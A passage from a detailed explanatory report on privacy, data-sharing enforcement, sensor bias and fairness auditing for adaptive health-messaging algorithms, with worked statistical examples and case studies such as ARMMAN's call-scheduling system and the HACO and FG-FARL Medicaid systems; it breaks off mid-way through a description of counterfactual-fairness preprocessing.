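A company can subtract a user's contribution exactly from a linear bandit's running sums, as it can from simple counts. For a larger model, it can prepare for deletions by dividing users into, say, ten groups and training a separate model on each. When someone leaves, the company retrains only her group's model, without her data. Each model learns from only a tenth of the users, so its messages may be less accurate.

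Deleting a person's data can reveal information about them. In the earlier example of twenty people, removing one woman's response raised message B's share from 9% to 12%. Someone who saw both figures and knew she had left could conclude that she had either walked after message A or ignored message B. The company can reduce this risk by processing deletions in batches or by adding noise to the updated sums.

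Differential privacy makes deletion less urgent when a small privacy budget covers a person's whole history, because the model is then almost the same with or without her data. This reasoning does not apply when the budget covers only one response at a time. Differential privacy also does not remove the legal duty to delete her stored records.

American regulators have sometimes ordered companies to destroy models. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers settled FTC allegations that Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children, had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental permission. The company paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and any algorithms it had built from them. An app maker that cannot separate lawful from unlawful data in its model risks losing the whole model.

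### Enforcement over sharing with advertisers

In the best-known American cases against health apps, the companies themselves sent the data to advertisers, often through ready-made code that developers add to an app to measure its use. None of these cases involved an attack on a model, so differential privacy in the learning algorithm would not have prevented the transfers.

| Company | What the authorities or users alleged | Result |
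|---|---|---|
| GoodRx, prescription discounts | It told Facebook, Google and others about users' medicines and conditions | $1.5 million penalty in 2023, and a ban on sharing health data for advertising |
| BetterHelp, online therapy | It promised privacy but gave Facebook, Snapchat and others users' email addresses and details from a mental health questionnaire | $7.8 million for refunds in 2023, and a similar ban |
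| Flo, period and pregnancy tracking | It promised privacy but sent Facebook and Google records of events such as a pregnancy | FTC settlement in 2021 without a fine, followed by a class action |

BetterHelp's case also shows that hashing email addresses does not hide them from a recipient that already has them. Hashing turns each address into a fixed string of characters. BetterHelp hashed the addresses before uploading them, which hid them from outsiders, but Facebook hashed its own users' addresses in the same way and looked for matches. According to the FTC, it matched more than four million people.

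The Flo class action extended the risk to the companies that receive the data. Flo settled for $8 million and Google for $48 million. Meta, Facebook's owner, went to trial, and in August 2025 a jury in San Francisco found that it had violated a California law against eavesdropping on confidential communications. That law allows $5,000 for each violation, so the potential damages for a class of millions far exceed the FTC's penalties.

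Even a browsing history can suggest that someone has a medical condition. In July 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay California $1.55 million over claims that it had, among other things, shared article titles with advertisers. Some of the titles suggested that the reader had just received a diagnosis.

Users often do not know about such transfers. *What Clinicians Should Tell Patients About Wearable Devices and Data Privacy* cites a survey of 106 people who used wearable medical or fitness apps, in which 53% did not know how their device handled their personal information. The review advises doctors to warn patients that manufacturers are very likely to share or sell their data.

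An app with an adaptive algorithm is especially at risk of leaking data because it needs to record whether people open its messages. If the developers use an advertising company's measurement code to do this, an event named "stress_prompt_opened" goes to that company as well as to the bandit algorithm. The developers can avoid this by recording rewards on their own server, giving events neutral names, and checking what the app transmits before each release.

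## Measuring whether some groups benefit less

An app that keeps its users' data safe can still help some of them far less than others. The company may never notice, because it usually tracks the average over all users, and a large group that does well can outweigh a small one that does badly. To find out, it has to estimate the effect of a message within each group of users, called the subgroup effect. Unequal effects have several causes, some of which arise before the algorithm sends any messages.

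### People missing from the data

People who can't afford a suitable phone never appear in the walking app's records, so analysing those records can't show what these people miss. Others leave soon after they join. *Achieving clinically meaningful outcomes in digital health* (Eiselt, Kirkendall and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which the median commercial health app kept fewer than 10% of its users for 90 days. In the studies it reviews, women engage more than men, people with severe symptoms tend to drop out early, and older users often struggle with the technology.

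Suppose 800 majority and 200 minority users join the walking app, and 80 of the majority users (10%) and 8 of the minority users (4%) are still active after 90 days. An audit of active users would measure the app's effect on minority users only from the eight who liked it enough to stay. The company should therefore start from everyone who enrolled and report how many left in each group.

Trials often fail to show this problem because researchers pay participants, help them set up the app and recruit motivated people, so fewer drop out than after a commercial launch. Researchers also seldom design for people with poor access. Mooney, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The inclusion and impact of digital determinants of health*, checked 19 trials of digital nutrition programmes for adolescents against nine criteria, including affordability, usability and algorithmic bias. They had planned to test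 whether programmes that met all the criteria worked better, but no programme met them all. Guan, Amara and colleagues, in *Toward Participatory Precision Health With Co-Designed Recommendations*, reviewed 61 JITAIs for people aged 10 to 25. They found widespread problems in how researchers reported the reliability of outcome measures and the selection of participants, so readers often cannot tell who is missing.

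### Heart-rate sensors and skin tone

Most smartwatches measure heart rate by shining green light into the skin and recording how much comes back as blood pulses through. Melanin absorbs green light, so the signal is weaker in darker skin. It is less clear whether this makes the displayed heart rate less accurate.

Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, compared three devices against a chest strap while 28 healthy adults rested, cycled and recovered. They measured skin tone with a colorimeter, whereas earlier researchers had judged it by eye. Ten participants (36%) had dark skin where they wore the devices.

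| Device | Did error rise with darker skin? | Share of unexplained missing data from dark-skinned participants | Share of outliers from dark-skinned participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch Series 8 | No | 50% | 61% |
| Garmin vivosmart 5 | No | 33% | 56% |
| SlateSafety BAND V2 | Yes, by about 1 beat per minute | 85% | 62% |

The small differences in accuracy are reassuring, but the team removed outliers before calculating them, which excluded the largest errors. The missing data matter more. The SlateSafety armband lost 20% of all readings. If 85% of the lost readings came from ten of the 28 people, the armband lost nearly half of those ten people's readings and only about 5% of everyone else's. In such a small group, a few failed sessions could produce that difference.

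Results from other recent studies differ. *Investigating the accuracy of Garmin PPG sensors on differing skin types* (2025) found that error generally did not vary with skin tone in its sample. Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues (2026), in *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones*, tested four watches on 58 people. The average error was 4.5% for people with the darkest skin in the study and 2.7% to 2.9% for the others, but only four people were in the darkest group. Each watch's average error was within 5 beats per minute, a common industry tolerance. Of ten older studies that Mulholland and colleagues cite from an earlier review, four found no difference, four found less accurate readings on darker skin, and two had mixed results. The evidence is also limited. Singh, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximetry Blood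 Oxygenation*, found only four studies of wearable pulse readings to include, with 176 people in total.

A missing pulse reading can do more damage than an error of one or two beats per minute, which would rarely change which message an app sends. If an app sends breathing exercises when a watch detects a raised pulse, a person whose watch often fails to record a pulse will receive fewer of them, and the algorithm will learn less about that person. A company can easily check for this by comparing how often readings are missing across groups of users.

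### Messages, rewards and feedback

Language can create a gap even when the sensors work equally well. If writers draft 60 messages in English and translate only 20 into Spanish, the algorithm has fewer options for Spanish speakers. Some translations may also be less effective than the originals. DIAMANTE offered its texts in both languages, but many companies add a second language only after the algorithm has learned from users of the first.

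The reward can also fit some people's circumstances better than others'. The walking app records a success if the person walks 500 steps within an hour of the prompt. If a bus driver reads the prompt at three but walks after her shift ends at five, the app records a failure. A wheelchair user may never register a success, however active the prompts make him. Counting app opens as successes instead would avoid both problems but favour people who enjoy using their phones, and Eiselt and colleagues warn that using an app is not the same as changing a health habit.

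Pooled learning adds to these problems because the largest group contributes most of the data. Feedback can then make an early difference permanent. Zhao (2026) points out in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that giving a group fewer resources can reduce the benefit observed in that group, which then seems to justify giving it even less.

A few unlucky early results can lead an algorithm to stop sending a small group a message that helps them. Suppose a message raises the chance of a walk from 30% to 40% in a small group, and the app keeps a separate estimate for that group. There is about a 5% chance that four or fewer of the first 20 messages lead to a walk. The estimated success rate would then be 20% or less, below the 30% rate without a message. If the algorithm then stopped sending the message, it would never collect the data to correct the estimate. Such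 a misleading result would be almost impossible in a group that had already received 800 messages.

### A message that helps most users and harms some

Suppose the walking app has 800 majority users and 200 minority users but doesn't record who belongs to which group. Without a certain message, 30% of each group go for a walk. With it, the share rises to 40% in the majority and falls to 25% in the minority, perhaps because the message recommends a park where minority users feel unsafe.

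The pooled effect is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = +7 percentage points, so an algorithm given only the pooled data learns to send the message to everyone. At each decision point, 370 people walk instead of 300. This apparent success combines 80 more walks in the majority with 10 fewer in the minority.

The algorithm is estimating exactly what its designers specified, so more data would only make its estimate of +7 more precise.

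### What different ideas of fairness imply

Whether the company has treated the minority unfairly depends on what it should equalise. The table compares three policies. To follow the last policy, the company would have to find out which group each person belongs to.

| | Send to nobody | Send to everyone | Send only to the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority users who walk | 30% | 40% | 40% |
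| Minority users who walk | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| Total walks per decision point | 300 | 370 | 380 |
| Equal treatment | Met | Met | Not met |
| Equal opportunity | Met, but nobody gains | Met | Not met |
| Equal benefit | Met, at zero | Not met | Not met |
| Equal outcome | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Priority for the worst off | Second best | Worst | Best |

Equal treatment means applying the same rule to everyone, regardless of group. Its defenders argue that institutions should deal with individuals, not categories. The US Department of Health and Human Services took this view in July 2026 when it narrowed its rules on racial discrimination, and its civil rights director said that such laws "protect Americans as individuals". The standard is easy to check and requires no sensitive data, but it lets a company keep sending a message that harms a minority.

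*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines equal opportunity in machine learning as giving people who merit a favourable decision the same chance of receiving it in every group. In the walking app, these are the people who would walk because of the message. The minority's average loss of 5 points could consist of 5% who walk only if the app prompts them and 10% who walk only if it does not. Sending the message only to the majority would exclude the 5% it would help. The company cannot identify them directly because it never observes what the same person would have done without the message.

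Equal benefit requires the same gain for both groups, but here minority users lose 5 points while everyone else gains 10. This standard fits the concern of Dinklo and colleagues with sharing benefits and burdens fairly, because minority users give up as much data and attention as everyone else but end up worse off. Equal outcome requires the same final walking rate for both groups. The health economists Culyer and Wagstaff argued in *Equity and Equality in Health and Health Care* (1993) that health care should bring people's health as close to equality as is feasible. Here the two standards agree because both groups start at 30%. If the minority started at 20%, it would need a larger gain to reach an equal outcome.

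The company can meet both standards by helping nobody, which is the obvious objection to them. Giving priority to the worst off avoids this problem. The philosopher John Rawls held that inequalities in a society's basic institutions are just only if they benefit its least advantaged members. Derek Parfit described a milder view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. On this view, sending the message to everyone could still be better than sending it to nobody, because 80 walks gained outweigh 10 lost if each lost walk counts less than eight times as much as each walk gained. Sending it only to the majority is better than either option.

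Zhao concludes that no single measure can settle such disputes and that researchers should report several and state which one they chose. A company can still act while the disputes continue. Sending the message to everyone produces fewer walks than sending it only to the majority, and it leaves the minority worse off than sending nothing. It ranks best only under the two standards that ignore average results within groups. An audit should therefore at least check whether any group does worse with the messages than without them.

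### Estimating the effect in each group

An adaptive algorithm makes simple comparisons misleading because it sends messages more often in situations where it predicts they will work. Suppose the app sends the minority a prompt at 90% of decision points in dry weather and 10% in wet weather. The prompt lowers the chance of walking by 5 percentage points in both, from 40% to 35% in dry weather and from 20% to 15% in wet weather. After 1,000 decisions in each kind of weather, the records would be as follows.

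| | Walks in dry weather | Walks in wet weather | Simple rate | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt sent | 315 of 900 | 15 of 100 | 33% | 25% |
| No prompt | 40 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 22% | 30% |

The app sends most of its prompts in dry weather, when people walk more anyway, so the 11-point difference between the simple walking rates with and without a prompt may be partly due to the weather.

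The remedy is to weight each result by one divided by the probability of the choice that the app made. A walk after a prompt in dry weather counts 1/0.9 times, and a walk after a prompt in wet weather counts 10 times. The total for prompts is 315/0.9 + 15/0.1 = 500 walks per 2,000 decisions, or 25%. The same calculation for silence gives 30%, which recovers the true loss of 5 points. In general, for a group with *n* decisions,

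effect = (1/*n*) × Σ [*A*·*Y*/*p* − (1 − *A*)·*Y*/(1 − *p*)],

where *A* is 1 if the app sent the message and 0 if not, *Y* is the reward, and *p* is the probability of sending at that moment.

The software must store *p* at every decision point, including those where it sent no message. An app that updates its policy every night cannot reliably reconstruct *p* later from the current policy. The software should also record when it could not send a message, for instance because the phone was off, and leave those moments out of the comparison.

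Each estimate needs a confidence interval, which the analyst can calculate by drawing people at random from the group, with repeats, recalculating the effect from all their decisions, and repeating this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The analyst should draw people rather than single decisions because one person's responses resemble each other. As Zhao warns, a noisy result that shows no difference between groups is not evidence that the effects are equal. For example, an interval from −12 to +14 points is compatible with serious harm.

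Checking one characteristic at a time can miss harm to people who share a combination of characteristics. Suppose a message raises walking by 12 points among English-speaking women and Spanish-speaking men, and lowers it by 2 points among English-speaking men and Spanish-speaking women. If the four groups are the same size, the average is +5 for women, men, English speakers and Spanish speakers alike, even though the message reduces walking for half of the users. But an analyst who checks many combinations is likely to find harm that isn't there. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real harm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The team should choose the most important combinations in advance and treat any unexpected result as a reason to collect new data.

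### How many decisions a small group needs

Statisticians often plan for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists, and 5% significance, a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. If every decision is independent, the number needed in each arm (message and silence) is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two walking rates. A slightly more exact formula gives 1,251 decisions per arm for the minority's drop from 30% to 25%, and 356 for the majority's rise from 30% to 40%. In round numbers, the company needs 1,250 to detect the harm and 360 to detect the benefit.

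The minority also supplies data at a quarter of the majority's rate. With one decision per person per day and a 50% chance of sending a message each time, the company could confirm the majority's gain within a day but would need almost two weeks to confirm the minority's loss. In a trial with 20 minority users, confirming that loss would take about four months.

A difference between the two groups is easier to detect than harm to the minority. The gap between +10 and −5 is 15 points, which the company could detect with about 180 minority decisions and 710 majority decisions per arm. An audit can therefore show that a message works less well for the minority long before it can show that the message harms them. The company should investigate as soon as the audit shows this difference, without waiting for proof of harm.

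Real decisions are not independent, so these figures are minimums. Suppose the effect of a message varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 200 minority users, this variation alone gives the estimated average effect in the wider minority group a standard error of 1.4 points. With 20 users, the standard error is 4.5 points, which is too large to detect a 5-point loss reliably. More months of data from the same 20 people would not reduce this error, so the company would need more people. Differential privacy adds further noise, which also affects small groups most.

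### Why the audit needs an exploration floor

The times above assume that the app sends the message half the time. Once the algorithm has learned the pooled effect of +7, it almost always sends the message, which leaves few decisions without a message for comparison. An exploration floor keeps the share of decisions without a message above a set minimum. The table shows how long the company would need to detect the minority's loss with 200 minority users and one decision a day.

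| Share of decisions with no message | Minority decisions needed in total | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 13 days |
| 20% | 4,000 | 20 days |
| 10% | 7,200 | 36 days |
| 5% | 13,800 | 69 days |
| 1% | 66,500 | 11 months |
| 0% | No number is enough | Never |

LowSalt4Life 2 caps the chance of sending a message at 95%, which corresponds to the 5% row. The cap keeps the algorithm learning and also makes an audit possible, because the weighting formula would divide by zero if the algorithm always sent a message.

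With a 5% floor, the app withholds a helpful message from 40 majority users a day, which loses about four walks. That loss is small compared with the benefit of detecting a message that reduces the minority's walks by ten a day. A higher floor during the first weeks, when the team knows least about each group, would allow earlier detection. The floor is harder to justify for messages whose absence could endanger someone, such as warnings about low blood sugar, and a company should test those in a supervised trial.

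### How coding distorted the HACO audit

Even a large audit can mislead if analysts put people in the wrong groups. *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes HACO, a system that learns from past records how care coordinators should contact and support patients. The records came from Waymark, a company that serves people on Medicaid, and covered 2.77 million decisions about 168,126 patients. The team compared groups by their average return, a score that falls when a patient has an emergency visit or an unplanned hospital stay.

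| Group | Number | Average return | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 95,832 | −0.184 | −0.186 to −0.182 |
| Male, including unknown sex | 72,294 | −0.195 | −0.197 to −0.193 |
| Black | 51,925 | −0.150 | −0.154 to −0.147 |
| White | 91,546 | −0.177 | −0.179 to −0.174 |
| Other race | 93,105 | −0.218 | −0.221 to −0.216 |

Men appear to do worse than women, and the difference is highly significant, but the team counted everyone of unknown sex as male, which they call a conservative choice. The table does not show how many people this affected. If a fifth of the "male" group had no recorded sex and their average return was −0.24, the average for known men would be about −0.184, the same as for women. The narrow confidence interval does not rule this out, because it reflects chance variation and not mistakes in coding.

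A better audit would report unknown sex as a separate group. The analysts could also count everyone in that group first as male and then as female, to see whether the conclusion changes. People with incomplete records may differ from other patients in ways that matter, for example if they joined during an emergency or distrusted the questions.

The race figures have a similar problem. "Other" is the largest category and has the worst results, so the company can see that something is wrong but not whom to help. The table also does not count every characteristic on the same basis, since the groups for sex add up to 168,126, while those for age and for race each add up to about 266,460.

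The audit also measures outcomes rather than benefit. The returns show what happened to each group under the coordinators' past decisions, and Basu and colleagues rightly describe the comparison as descriptive, not causal. Black patients had the best average return, which could mean that they had fewer emergencies or that they found it harder to get to a hospital when they had one. A score based on hospital use would count both as success. To learn whether the coordinators' actions helped one group more than another, the team would need to compare different actions within each group.

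### Collecting sensitive characteristics for an audit

A company has to know its users' ethnicity or disability to audit by either, and the law often discourages it from asking. Disability is health data, and ethnic origin has the same special protection under the GDPR, so the walking company would most likely need explicit consent to ask about either. The protection also covers inferred data, so guessing ethnicity from names would not avoid the problem. Age, sex and preferred language are ordinary personal data.

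The company could ask volunteers for these details and explain that it will use the answers only to check whether the app works equally well for everyone. It should store them separately from the data the bandit uses. Volunteers may differ from people who decline, so the company should also compare the two groups on data it already has, such as step counts and how long they keep using the app.

In the United States, the most specific duty comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Section 1557 forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* sets out the implementing rules, including § 92.210 on "patient care decision support tools". According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, this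 term covers both software and paper flowcharts, including tools that recommend how to manage a disease, but only if they relate to clinical decisions.

The clinic that prescribes the diabetes app is therefore probably covered if it treats Medicaid patients. The walking company is not covered because it receives no federal money. A covered clinic must make reasonable efforts to identify which of its tools use inputs that measure a protected characteristic. It must also make "reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination" for each of those tools, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations. HHS has told clinics that the duty to identify such tools is ongoing and that the rule prescribes no particular steps.

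The duty to identify risky tools would cover an algorithm that uses age and gender, as DIAMANTE's did, but not the pooled algorithm in the worked example, which harms the minority precisely because it has no information about groups. The general ban on discrimination still applies to the pooled algorithm, but the duty to identify risk would not lead the clinic to examine it.

Clinics had to comply by 1 May 2025. The American College of Radiology noted at the time that HHS had removed guidance from its website and reorganised, leaving its enforcement plans unclear. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the Section 1557 rules that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) does not list § 92.210 among the affected provisions and states that the rest of the rule remains in force. In June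 2026 HHS said it would continue to enforce the protections for race, national origin, age and disability, as well as the sex discrimination protections that the ruling left intact.

A month later HHS changed its rules under a different law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. HHS no longer treats a practice as a violation merely because it affects one racial group worse than another. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, reports that the change applies only to Title VI. HHS also removed a provision that let funded organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they served inadequately.

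Choosing messages by race is therefore riskier for a clinic than measuring the messages' effects by race. Measurement also remains useful as a defence, because HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional. A clinic that has found a disparity, looked for the cause and recorded its response is in a better position than one that never checked.

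## Adjusting the algorithm to serve groups fairly

Suppose an audit confirms that the walking app's park message raises walking by 10 percentage points in the majority and lowers it by 5 in the minority. The company can correct this in several ways, listed here from simplest to most complex.

| Correction | What it needs | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better messages or sensors | The reason the group does badly | Writing, translation, testing or new devices | The team guesses the reason wrongly |
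| Partial pooling, with a separate estimate for each group | Each user's group, and enough data from it | Slower learning, and sensitive data to protect | A small group's estimate stays close to the majority's |
| A changed reward | Agreement on whose gains count for more | Some total benefit | The new reward has effects nobody intended |
| Constraints on the policy | A measurable limit, such as a minimum chance of a call | Some total benefit | The algorithm meets the limit without helping the group |
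| Preprocessing of the data | Each user's group, and a model of how it affects the data | Modelling work, and some total benefit | The model is wrong, or it removes differences in real need |

### Better messages and sensors

The simplest correction is to add a message and leave the algorithm unchanged. If minority users feel unsafe in the park, the company can write a message that suggests walking indoors or with a friend. The pooled algorithm may not adopt it, however. A new message that raises walking by 8 points in both groups would replace the park message, because the park message's pooled effect is 7. A message that raises walking by 6 points in both groups would not replace it, even though the new message harms neither group. The company would then have to withdraw the park message itself, and the increase in walking among majority users would be 4 points smaller.

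If a watch loses more readings from people with darker skin, the company can support a better device or have the app use the step count when readings are missing. The second option is cheaper but makes the timing of messages less precise.

Practical fixes of this kind helped some users of ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated voice messages to pregnant women and new mothers. About 90% of these women live below the international poverty line. Health workers also phone some of them personally. In *SAHELI for Mobile Health Programs in Maternal and Child Care*, Verma, Singh and colleagues (2023) reached 306 people a year after such calls, and 134 remembered the details. Half of those 134 said they listened more regularly because they now knew more about the programme. Another 28 credited a corrected delivery date, a new time slot or a new phone number. A wrong delivery date brings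 a woman advice for the wrong stage of pregnancy, and no learning algorithm could have made up for that. The other 172 people did not recall the call, so these answers probably overstate its effect.

### Partial pooling and how long it takes

In its simplest form, partial pooling estimates the effect of a message on a group, or on one person, as

estimate = *w* × own effect + (1 − *w*) × average effect, with *w* = τ²/(τ² + *s*²).

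Here τ is how much the true effect varies between people, and *s* is the standard error of the group's or person's own data. In the walking app, 80% of users gain 10 points and 20% lose 5, so τ is 6 points and the average effect is +7. The estimated effect for the 20% who lose points falls below zero once *w* exceeds 7/12. This typically takes about 310 decisions if the app sends the message half the time.

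At one decision per user per day, 200 minority users supply those 310 decisions in two days, and 20 users in 16 days. If the company doesn't know who belongs to the minority, it can apply partial pooling to each person instead, but one person takes about ten months to supply that many decisions. Until then, the app would usually keep treating the message as helpful for that person.

The method can also fail if designers choose τ badly. If they assume that people hardly differ and set τ at 2 points, the minority needs about 2,800 decisions instead of 310. With 20 users, that takes more than four months.

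SAHELI, the system that chooses which women ARMMAN's health workers phone, had too few records of what happens after a call to forecast each woman's behaviour separately. The team therefore sorted women into 20 clusters by how their listening changed when they were not called, and gave everyone in a cluster the same forecast. The system assigns a new user to a cluster using details such as age, language and income. Adding her first six weeks of listening would have reduced the forecasting error slightly, from 0.40 to 0.37, but would also have put too many women into a few large clusters, within which the system could only choose at random. A woman who behaves unlike others of her age and income still gets the wrong forecast.

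### Changing the reward

The walking app could count steps for the rest of the day instead of for one hour, so that the bus driver who walks after her shift gets credit. This would make the signal noisier, because more of the walks counted would have happened anyway.

The company could also give more weight to the minority's walks, but in the park example this achieves little. The pooled algorithm still sends the message to everyone unless those walks count more than eight times as much as the majority's, and then it sends the message to nobody. An algorithm that uses each user's group needs no weights, since it can send the message only to people who benefit from it.

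The weight on each subgroup matters more when users compete for something. Automated calls can involve competition because a phone system can place only so many calls in a popular hour. If the lines have spare capacity, one user can get a better hour without another losing theirs. Athey (2024) describes an automated advice service with 91 combinations of hour and day, where changing the subgroup weights changes who gets the hours when people tend to answer. *Learning to Call* (2025) describes ARMMAN's test of a bandit that also picks call times.

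### When a health worker's call is rationed

The walking company can send unlimited messages, so it can stop harming the minority without taking anything from the majority. Live calls are much scarcer. According to *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (2025), ARMMAN has about 200,000 women enrolled at any one time and staff for 1,000 live calls a week, so each woman gets at most one. A fairness rule that gives a call to one woman therefore takes it from another.

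SAHELI treats the choice of whom to phone as a restless multi-armed bandit. Each woman is an "arm" who is either listening to the messages or not, and "restless" means that her state can change even if nobody phones her. Each week the system ranks women by the Whittle index, which is the hypothetical bonus for not calling a woman that would make calling and not calling her equally good. A high index means that a call would achieve a lot.

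Suppose a call would raise one woman's chance of listening next week from 10% to 40%, another's from 70% to 75%, and a third's from 2% to 5%. Calculated over one week only, their indices are 0.30, 0.05 and 0.03. The third woman ranks last, although she may need help the most.

The ranking makes better use of the calls. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, report on five years of the project, which reached more than 350,000 mothers. In a seven-week pilot with 23,003 women, calling women according to the ranking reduced the decline in listening by 32% compared with no calls. Calling women in rotation reduced it by 5%, which could be due to chance. In a later study, women who had received calls scored higher on a question about taking calcium tablets after the birth (0.31 against 0.24), so being left off the list may affect health as well as listening.

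In the 2023 analysis by Verma and colleagues, 5,000 women in the SAHELI group listened for an average of 12 seconds longer over three months than a similar group without calls. The quarter who had listened least gained the most, averaging 39 seconds compared with about 3 seconds for everyone else. But SAHELI excludes women who have not listened to any message for six weeks, because many of their numbers are wrong or out of service. That rule saves calls, but it can also exclude a woman who has temporarily lost access to a shared phone.

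The five-year report gives no results by caste, religion or income, so it is unknown whether the system serves social groups equally. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) explains that ARMMAN did not collect caste or religion and tested for fairness using education and income instead. ARMMAN now plans to break down its results by caste, class, religion, age and tribal status, which will require some of the data it previously avoided collecting.

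### Changing who gets the calls

SAHELI's algorithm received a reward of 1 for each woman who listened and 0 for each who did not. Jain, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) report in *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* that ARMMAN's staff found the algorithm therefore gave similar priority to women with very different risks of complications. Lower-risk women often had other sources of support, so their listening mattered less. Setting new rewards by hand could make the results even less fair.

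The team instead let health experts give a general instruction, such as "move calls from low-risk to high-risk women". Software rewrites past call lists to follow the instruction, choosing at random among the eligible women, and then works out which rewards would have produced the rewritten lists. On records from a 2021 deployment, the learned rewards brought the calls closer to the experts' goals. Because the method follows the experts' instructions, it also reproduces any mistakes in them.

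A constraint can protect people directly by guaranteeing everyone a minimum chance of selection, as in *Planning to Fairly Allocate* (Herlihy, Prins and colleagues, 2021). At ARMMAN's scale, that minimum would have to be tiny. A weekly minimum of 0.5% would use all 1,000 calls, so the system would be choosing women at random. A minimum of 0.1% would use 200 calls, and a woman with only that minimum would have about a 4% chance of a call in 40 weeks.

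Singh, Tambe and Taneja, in *Towards Fairness Constrained Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, penalise the algorithm when the women it selects differ from the whole population. This spreads calls more evenly, but groups can still benefit unequally if some need more help than others.

Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, focus on each group's results. In one example, they divide two units of help between two groups. Group 1's benefit is 2*b* + 1 and group 2's is 4(*b* + 1), where *b* is the number of units the group receives.

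| Goal | Units for groups 1 and 2 | Benefit to group 1 | Benefit to group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0 and 2 | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Highest product (Nash welfare) | 1 and 1 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Best result for the worse-off group (maximin) | 2 and 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

In their simulation of a maternal health programme, policies that pursued the maximin or Nash goal reduced the total benefit by at most 15% and made results two to four times more equal. But the simulated groups differed only in how readily people responded to a call, and the team set the response rates itself. Real planners have to estimate these rates, and the estimates are least reliable for small groups. Verma, Zhao and colleagues (2024) address this in *Group Fairness in Predict-Then-Optimize Settings for Restless Bandits* by learning the rates and dividing the calls between groups in a single procedure. They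 report much greater equity for little loss of benefit on synthetic and real datasets, though not in a live programme.

### Safety thresholds for each group

A constraint can also determine which past decisions an algorithm learns from. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*, present FG-FARL, a system that recommends how care coordinators should contact patients. FG-FARL builds on their earlier system, HACO, and uses records from the same company, Waymark.

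FG-FARL estimates the risk of an adverse event, such as an emergency visit, in each recorded situation, then learns from what coordinators did in the situations it counts as safe. HACO uses one risk threshold for everyone, so a group with many high-risk situations contributes less to what the algorithm learns. FG-FARL sets a threshold for each group in one of two ways. The equal-coverage version counts about the same share of every group's situations as safe. The capped-harm version counts as many as it can while keeping adverse events among them below the same limit for every group.

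| Results by race | Equal coverage | Capped harm |
|---|---|---|
| Situations counted as safe, lowest and highest group | 87.5% and 88.1% | 99.6% and 99.7% |
| Adverse events among them, lowest and highest group | 1.1% and 1.2% | 1.6% and 1.8% |
| Estimated value (closer to zero is better) | −0.157 | −0.157 |

The method produces the similar coverage rates by design, but results for patients still differed between groups. The estimated value was −0.123 for Black patients, −0.127 for White patients, −0.199 for Hispanic patients and −0.206 for those recorded as "Other". The paper describes the groups' estimates as overlapping, but the 95% intervals for White and "Other" patients do not overlap.

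All these figures come from past records, and no coordinator followed the system's advice. On the main estimate of value, FG-FARL, HACO and plain imitation of the coordinators differed only in the sixth decimal place. Basu and colleagues warn against reading much into this similarity, because adverse events are rare and the estimate uses few details about each patient. A neural-network estimate ranged from −4.3 to +4.2, although the reward can't be above zero. The records therefore can't show whether FG-FARL would help patients.

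Equal coverage can also weaken protection for the group at greatest risk. Suppose the riskiest tenth of situations starts at a predicted risk of 4% in one group and 8% in another. A situation with a 6% risk would then count as unsafe in the first group and safe in the second.

### Counterfactual fairness when choices follow one another

The corrections so far compare groups. Counterfactual fairness applies to each person and requires that she would have received the same choices if a protected attribute, such as her ethnicity or sex, had been different. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to choices an algorithm makes week after week.

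For example, research suggests that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions, for cultural reasons, despite being more sensitive to pain. An algorithm that gives more counselling to people who report more pain would give Hispanic patients too little, even if it had no data on their ethnicity. The effect can build up, because this week's counselling influences next week's report.

Let *Z* be the protected attribute and *h* the person's history up to week *t*. A policy is counterfactually fair if, for every action *a* and every other value *z′*,

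P(*A*ₜ = *a* if *Z* had been *z′* | *h*) = P(*A*ₜ = *a* with *Z* as it is | *h*).

The definition holds the person's earlier treatments fixed. It requires fair choices from now on but does not make up for unfair ones in the past.

Nobody can observe the same person with a different ethnicity, so the method estimates what her data would have been.

1. It fits a model that predicts next week's state and reward from this week's state, the action and the protected attribute.
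2. For the first week, it subtracts the average for the person's own group from her state and adds the average for the other group.
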